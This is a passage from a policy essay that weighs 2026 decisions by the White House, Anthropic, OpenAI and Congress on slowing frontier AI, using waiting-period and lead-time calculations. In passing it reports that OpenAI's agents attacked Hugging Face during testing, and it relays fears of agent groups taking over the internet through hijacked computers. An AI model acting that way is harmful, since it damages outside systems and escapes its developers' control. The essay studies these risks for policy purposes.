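- Calling one outcome infinitely bad. Any rule then passes, however small its effect, and changing the probability from 1 percent to one in a billion makes no difference to the answer. Winter and Bullock point out that the benefits of AI could claim to be infinite too, for example if it prevented a nuclear war, and then the calculation can't choose between them.

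## Checking decisions already made by governments and companies

In 2026 the White House, Anthropic, OpenAI and members of Congress all had to weigh safety against speed. They argued mostly in words, but the same test applies: how important each of them said AI was, how much delay their restraint causes, how it affects the lead, how much danger it removes, and which term they left out.

### The Trump administration

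Judging by his public statements, Trump values being first very highly and gives the danger almost no weight. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, he answered Amodei's September call for a slowdown with "whoever wins AI wins". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that he also called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". If there is no danger to remove, no rule that has any drawback can pass the test.

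Trump also has an economic reason to oppose a slowdown. He sees AI as an engine for the American stock market, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). About 40 percent of that market is now tied to hopes for AI, and a third of American wealth is in the same shares, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that AI shares fell worldwide on September 14 after industry leaders called for slower progress. The comparison of rules in the previous section left out such losses because it set the cost of waiting at zero. But markets can recover, and a serious AI accident would hurt the same shares.

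The administration's actions only partly match its statements. In February 2026 the White House told a leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill there, and the bill died, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Like California's SB 53, the bill would have made the largest developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It was a form of Rule A (disclosure and testing). The previous section estimated that Rule A shortens the lead by about three days and, to be worth the delay, has to reduce catastrophe risk by only about 0.1 percentage points. The extra delay would have been even shorter for companies that already complied with California's law. The White House would have a better case if dozens of states imposed conflicting duties.

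Officials have since moved towards much heavier control. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock dates the change to April, when Anthropic announced the Mythos model and its hacking abilities. In June the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Hashim, Irwin and Ford write in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that a bill requiring approval before each release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. The June suspension supports their description, but it doesn't show that every new model now needs approval.

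An administration that rejected Rule A therefore seems to practise something closer to Rule B (a hold before public release). If the suspension had slowed all American developers by three weeks, it would have lowered the country's chance of being first by about 1.7 percentage points. It would then have needed to remove almost 0.9 points of risk, about eight times as much as Rule A. The country's chance probably fell by much less, because the suspension affected only one company's models.

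The best argument for this approach is that officials can stop one dangerous model and leave the others alone, which is less disruptive than a fixed hold on all of them. Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate, Reuters reports. But a government could also use this power against a company it dislikes. The administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, and without published criteria outsiders can't easily tell whether the June suspension was a fair judgment of risk.

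The September accord is much lighter. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed it with Trump. AP describes it as voluntary and mainly about having internal and external auditors assess safety, though it leaves room for later regulation. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. Hashim and colleagues report that the force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire their outside auditors.

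Auditors can work while development continues, so the accord should delay development about as little as Rule A. Its benefit depends on what happens when an auditor finds a problem, and under a voluntary accord the company may be free to continue development anyway. Nat Purser, whose institute supports mandatory audits, told AP that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful and people understand less about why the models act as they do.

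A government certain that the danger is a hoax would need no auditors or approvals. The administration's officials may take hacking and other misuse seriously while dismissing the risk of losing control. Approving releases makes sense on that view, because criminals can't easily misuse a model that only its developer can access. But approving releases does little about accidents inside a company, such as the one that led to the Hugging Face breach. If AI is powerful enough to decide who wins, an accident with an unreleased model could also be very serious, and the administration leaves this out of its public case.

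### Anthropic

Anthropic treats AI's importance as a reason for both caution and speed. AP reports that Amodei said last year there was a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". Anthropic also argues that democracies must lead in AI because the Chinese Communist Party could use it to cement authoritarian rule. Amodei sees harm in waiting, too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

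In February 2026 Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for dangerous models, and dropped its promise to pause even if competitors did not. The *Precipice* model can be used to defend this change. In the model, when a safety rule bound only the leader, the follower won and the chance of disaster rose from 40 to 50 percent. A company that pauses alone may therefore let a less careful competitor take the lead.

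In June, Anthropic pledged to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. A conditional promise like this lets every company wait for the others. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a blog critical of Anthropic, makes this objection and argues that this is "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival will always refuse.

In his September essay, Amodei asks the whole industry to slow down because of AI's growing role in building its successors and because of the Hugging Face breach. He fears that within six to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on standards and limits, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian countries.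 He writes that an extra "year or two" before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

It is hard to see where a year or two would come from. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Amodei himself says American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Suppose American companies slow down by 12 months and Chinese companies, with less to copy, by six. A seven-month lead then shrinks to one month, and America's chance of being first falls by about 36 percentage points. If a rival's victory is half as bad as a catastrophe, the slowdown has to remove 18 points of risk to be worthwhile, which is most of Amodei's one in four. If a rival's victory is only a tenth as bad, 3.6 points is enough.

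Amodei also wants stronger protection against theft and unauthorised distillation, along with limits on chip exports, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Stopping theft and distillation alone wouldn't provide the extra year. By the earlier estimates, America's lead would grow to about 13 months, but Chinese companies would no longer slow down when American ones did, so a 12-month slowdown would again leave a lead of one month. Chip controls are more useful because they slow Chinese developers directly. For a second year, the controls would have to work very well or China would have to slow down too. Amodei admits that some of his steps may be much harder to achieve than others.

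### What Anthropic's waiting periods add up to

On November 30 Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which gives figures for part of the plan. He calls for a law that would include a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement. A company that trained a much more capable model would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance the next one, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Amodei also wants regulators to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but he proposes no values for the thresholds. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment.

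In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds 14 days so inadequate that he is almost speechless. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off, which he considers optimistic. The table applies the waits to that many generations. The delay is shorter than the wait because researchers can keep using the older model during the wait.

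| Wait for each model | Total wait over six models | Delay if each new model would double the pace | Delay if it would quadruple the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 12 weeks | 6 weeks | 9 weeks |
| 60 days | 12 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| 90 days | 18 months | 9 months | 13.5 months |

Anthropic's own rule would delay it by only a few weeks over the whole period. The proposed law would cause a delay much closer to the extra year that Amodei asked for in September, so it again raises the problem of competition with China. If the law delays American developers by six months and Chinese developers by three, America's chance of being first falls by about 12 percentage points, and the law would have to reduce risk by about six percentage points to justify the delay.

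A fixed 60-day wait should appeal to people who disagree about AI's importance, because it slows development only a little if the sceptics are right and much more if there is an intelligence explosion. It would make little difference to a generation that takes a year to build, but if AI systems could build their successors in two weeks, the wait would be most of the cycle.

### What Anthropic has given up

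Anthropic has delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic is three months ahead of its nearest American rival, six weeks is almost half its lead. The United States loses much less because other American developers can continue.

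Google kept up its pace, releasing four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, and says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. But these releases aren't evidence that Google gained from Anthropic's delay, because a model that Anthropic had started training in November would probably not have been ready to compete with them.

Anthropic's earlier decision to hold back Mythos from February to June gives more evidence of what a company loses by delaying a release. Amodei later wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Tech Trenches reports. The estimate is plausible, though he has an interest in making the sacrifice sound large. A hold slows followers that depend on copying released models, but a rival with plenty of chips and its own research can keep going. Under Rule B, a company may therefore lose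 a good deal of its lead over American competitors while the country loses little of its lead over China.

Tech Trenches also points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. The company's filing for its stock market listing had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month". False statements to investors carry legal risk, so the blog's author believes Anthropic did delay something. But the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough for training to start.

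Anthropic seems to be using the time. Diario TI reports that it has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work and plans to add more than 100 others. The company also says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. These steps are better evidence than a promise to be careful, but the number of problems fixed can't show how far the chance of catastrophe has fallen.

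### What Amodei's case leaves out

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. The answers affect the value of being first, which determines whether a year's slowdown in the calculation above has to remove 3.6 points of risk or 18.

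Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi asks whether he would want one if every relevant country joined. A mutual pause would remove the main obstacle if that obstacle is China. If Amodei would still oppose it because of AI's benefits, he needs to weigh the harm of delaying those benefits against the risk the pause would remove. thezvi adds that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely, or why Anthropic would notice if it couldn't.

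Anthropic's lobbying also fits poorly with its founder's essays. In June Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that transparency alone was no longer enough and that governments needed a larger role. But in October the company was privately showing legislators a draft bill that would limit when the government could block a model. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage. Reuters reports that the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to block the model, and that no other federal agency could suspend one. The draft would also have overridden some state laws.

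Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft bill might make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Bullock called the bill "pretty reasonable" and better than what other frontier companies had done, though weaker than a competing House bill. Six weeks later Amodei asked for powers to block training and internal use too, and for states to remain free to go further in most areas. He may have changed his mind, but anyone judging Anthropic's position should look at the bills it supports as well as the essays.

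### OpenAI

OpenAI paused training in 2026 and shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to The Indian Express, Altman agreed with Amodei that "we need to pace the frontier" and said the subject had dominated recent discussions at OpenAI. The company also promised, as Anthropic had, to admit outside evaluators.

A training pause can delay a company's next model by as long as the pause lasts, while shelving a finished model, like Rule B, mainly loses sales. The pauses deal more directly with the danger OpenAI had just experienced, since its agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, not after a release. The pauses shrink America's lead only if OpenAI was at the front or if other leading companies paused too.

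Public figures for how much progress OpenAI lost are hard to find, as is a clear account of when normal training resumed, so it is difficult to say whether the pauses were worthwhile. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic's temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. The same objection applies to OpenAI. To judge its pauses, an outsider would need to know what the company had to fix before restarting and whether anyone else checked that it had.

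Embedded evaluators could do some of that checking, but thezvi writes that the companies have not given them the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. Hashim and Irwin report that OpenAI also fired three employees in October, and that one of them believed this was because they had put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. If that person's account of the dispute is right, OpenAI has lost some of the people most likely to notice that a pause was ending too early.

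### Three bills in Congress

Three bills would replace companies' own decisions with binding rules. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to arrange tests of advanced AI, and would allow the government to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ most in how they restrain developers.

| Bill | Main restraint | Closest rule | What its cost in time depends on |
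|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Audits, with a power to suspend development in an emergency | Rule A | How often the government uses the power |
| MONITOR Act | A licence before release | Rule B | How long approval takes |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Limits on the growth of capabilities or on inputs | Rule C | Where the limits are set, and whether China slows down |

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Under the bill, the government would license independent organisations to assess developers, and the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN. The original bill would have overridden state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, but Trahan's November revision would let more protective state laws stand, Broadband Breakfast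 reports. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supports the bill, argues that competing independent verifiers can keep up with AI better than fixed rules can.

In most years the FRONTIER Act would delay developers about as little as Rule A would. Its weak point is the word "imminent". In Gan's scenario most of the danger comes at the very end, so a government that waited until the risk was imminent would have very little time to act.

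Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make approval before release a legal requirement. A licensing law could give companies clearer standards than the administration's present practice. But it could also make every developer wait for an official decision, and the earlier evidence on drug approvals shows that how long they wait depends heavily on how the regulator works. The licence applies to release, so it might have little effect on internal research.

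The SAFE AI Act draft comes from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, and most of it would take effect 18 months after enactment. If it became law in January 2027, its main limits would start in July 2028. The dangerous period in Gan's scenario also lasts 18 months, so if AI could fully automate software engineering on the day the bill passed, the limits would start just as that period ended. The delay would give the regulator time to hire people and learn to measure capabilities, but legislators would have to vote without knowing how long America's lead will be when the limits begin.

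Some legislators want less than these bills and others want much more. Senate Majority Leader John Thune told reporters that Congress could add guardrails without harming America's ability to stay ahead "in any way". That is nearly true of a rule that causes a three-day delay, but it can't be true of every limit on development. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Casar argues that the country must ban "AI too powerful for humans to control". If nobody could control such a system, there would be no benefit in building it first. But a ban in one country would not remove the danger from systems built in other countries, so this argument supports a treaty rather than a national ban.

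None of these proposals is likely to become law soon. Trump has suggested that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in January, according to Lau and colleagues, so if everyone voted, supporters would need as many as 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

### The AI Futures Project's alternative

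The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Gan's scenario, proposed its own rules for the US in August 2026. Its *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options.

- **A temporary pause.** Companies would use all their computing power to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. This is a stopgap until the government has something better.
- **Fixed shares.** Companies would use at least 70 percent of their computing power for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for capability research.
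- **Older models only.** Companies could use AI in their research only if they had finished training it at least nine months earlier.
- **A limit on risk.** Independent assessors inside each company would estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep it below, for example, 1 percent a month.

The second option would discourage companies from labelling capability research as safety research by requiring them to publish the code and results from their safety share, with limited exceptions. A company that did capability research there would pay for it and then share the benefits with its competitors. However, companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful. The group would therefore start with a share of about 5 percent and raise it once the arrangement worked.

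A rough calculation shows how much the fixed shares would slow a company down. Suppose capability research now uses half of the company's computing power, as in Gan's scenario. The AI Futures Project assumes that safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of computing power would, so capability research would effectively fall to 10 percent. That fivefold cut would mean a delay of about 7.5 months, at 3.25 months per doubling. If Chinese developers slow down by half as much, America's chance of being first falls by about 17 percentage points, and the rule has to remove about 8.5 points of risk to make up for it.

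The risk limit in the group's worked example removes 35 points, but the group chose those figures only to illustrate its fourth option. 8.5 points is more than the entire risk for someone who accepts the lower survey estimate of 5 percent, and most of the risk for someone who accepts 10 percent. People who agree that AI will be supremely important could still disagree about this rule because they disagree about how dangerous AI is at the current pace.

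The AI Futures Project puts America's lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because it would have less to copy or steal. If China came close to taking the lead, America could speed up again. The group also suggests that slowing down while improving security might lengthen the lead, since today's companies can't protect their models from a determined government. Both arguments are reasonable, but the first works only if American officials know how advanced China's unreleased models are.

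The older-models option works like Amodei's waiting period, but lasts nine months rather than his 60 to 90 days or Anthropic's 14. The AI Futures Project likes it partly because it slows development most when AI is most capable and extra time is most valuable for safety research. In Gan's comparison, however, the extra time sometimes raised the chance of catastrophe. Whether the delay reduces risk depends on how much safety research companies can do in that time. Amodei's exemption for safety work should help, but only if companies use it honestly.

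A monthly limit on risk has a different weakness, which is that the total risk grows the longer development takes. If three companies each run a 1 percent risk of disaster every month, the total chance of disaster is about 42 percent over 18 months and 60 percent over 30. A company could obey the limit and still leave the world in more danger by taking longer, so the limit would have to become stricter as development slowed. The limit also depends on assessors' judgment, and the AI Futures Project warns that a hostile government could use such judgments to punish a particular company, which is harder to do with fixed shares that apply to everyone.

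The group's members are confident that strong pacing should begin once AI can fully automate software engineering. Their median estimates for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether strong pacing would already be worthwhile, but all favour a moderate trial now, such as reserving 5 to 20 percent of computing power for safety research. They also think the government could order a pause with almost no preparation. If so, Congress could immediately allow a temporary pause and still take 18 months to prepare the limits that need trained inspectors.
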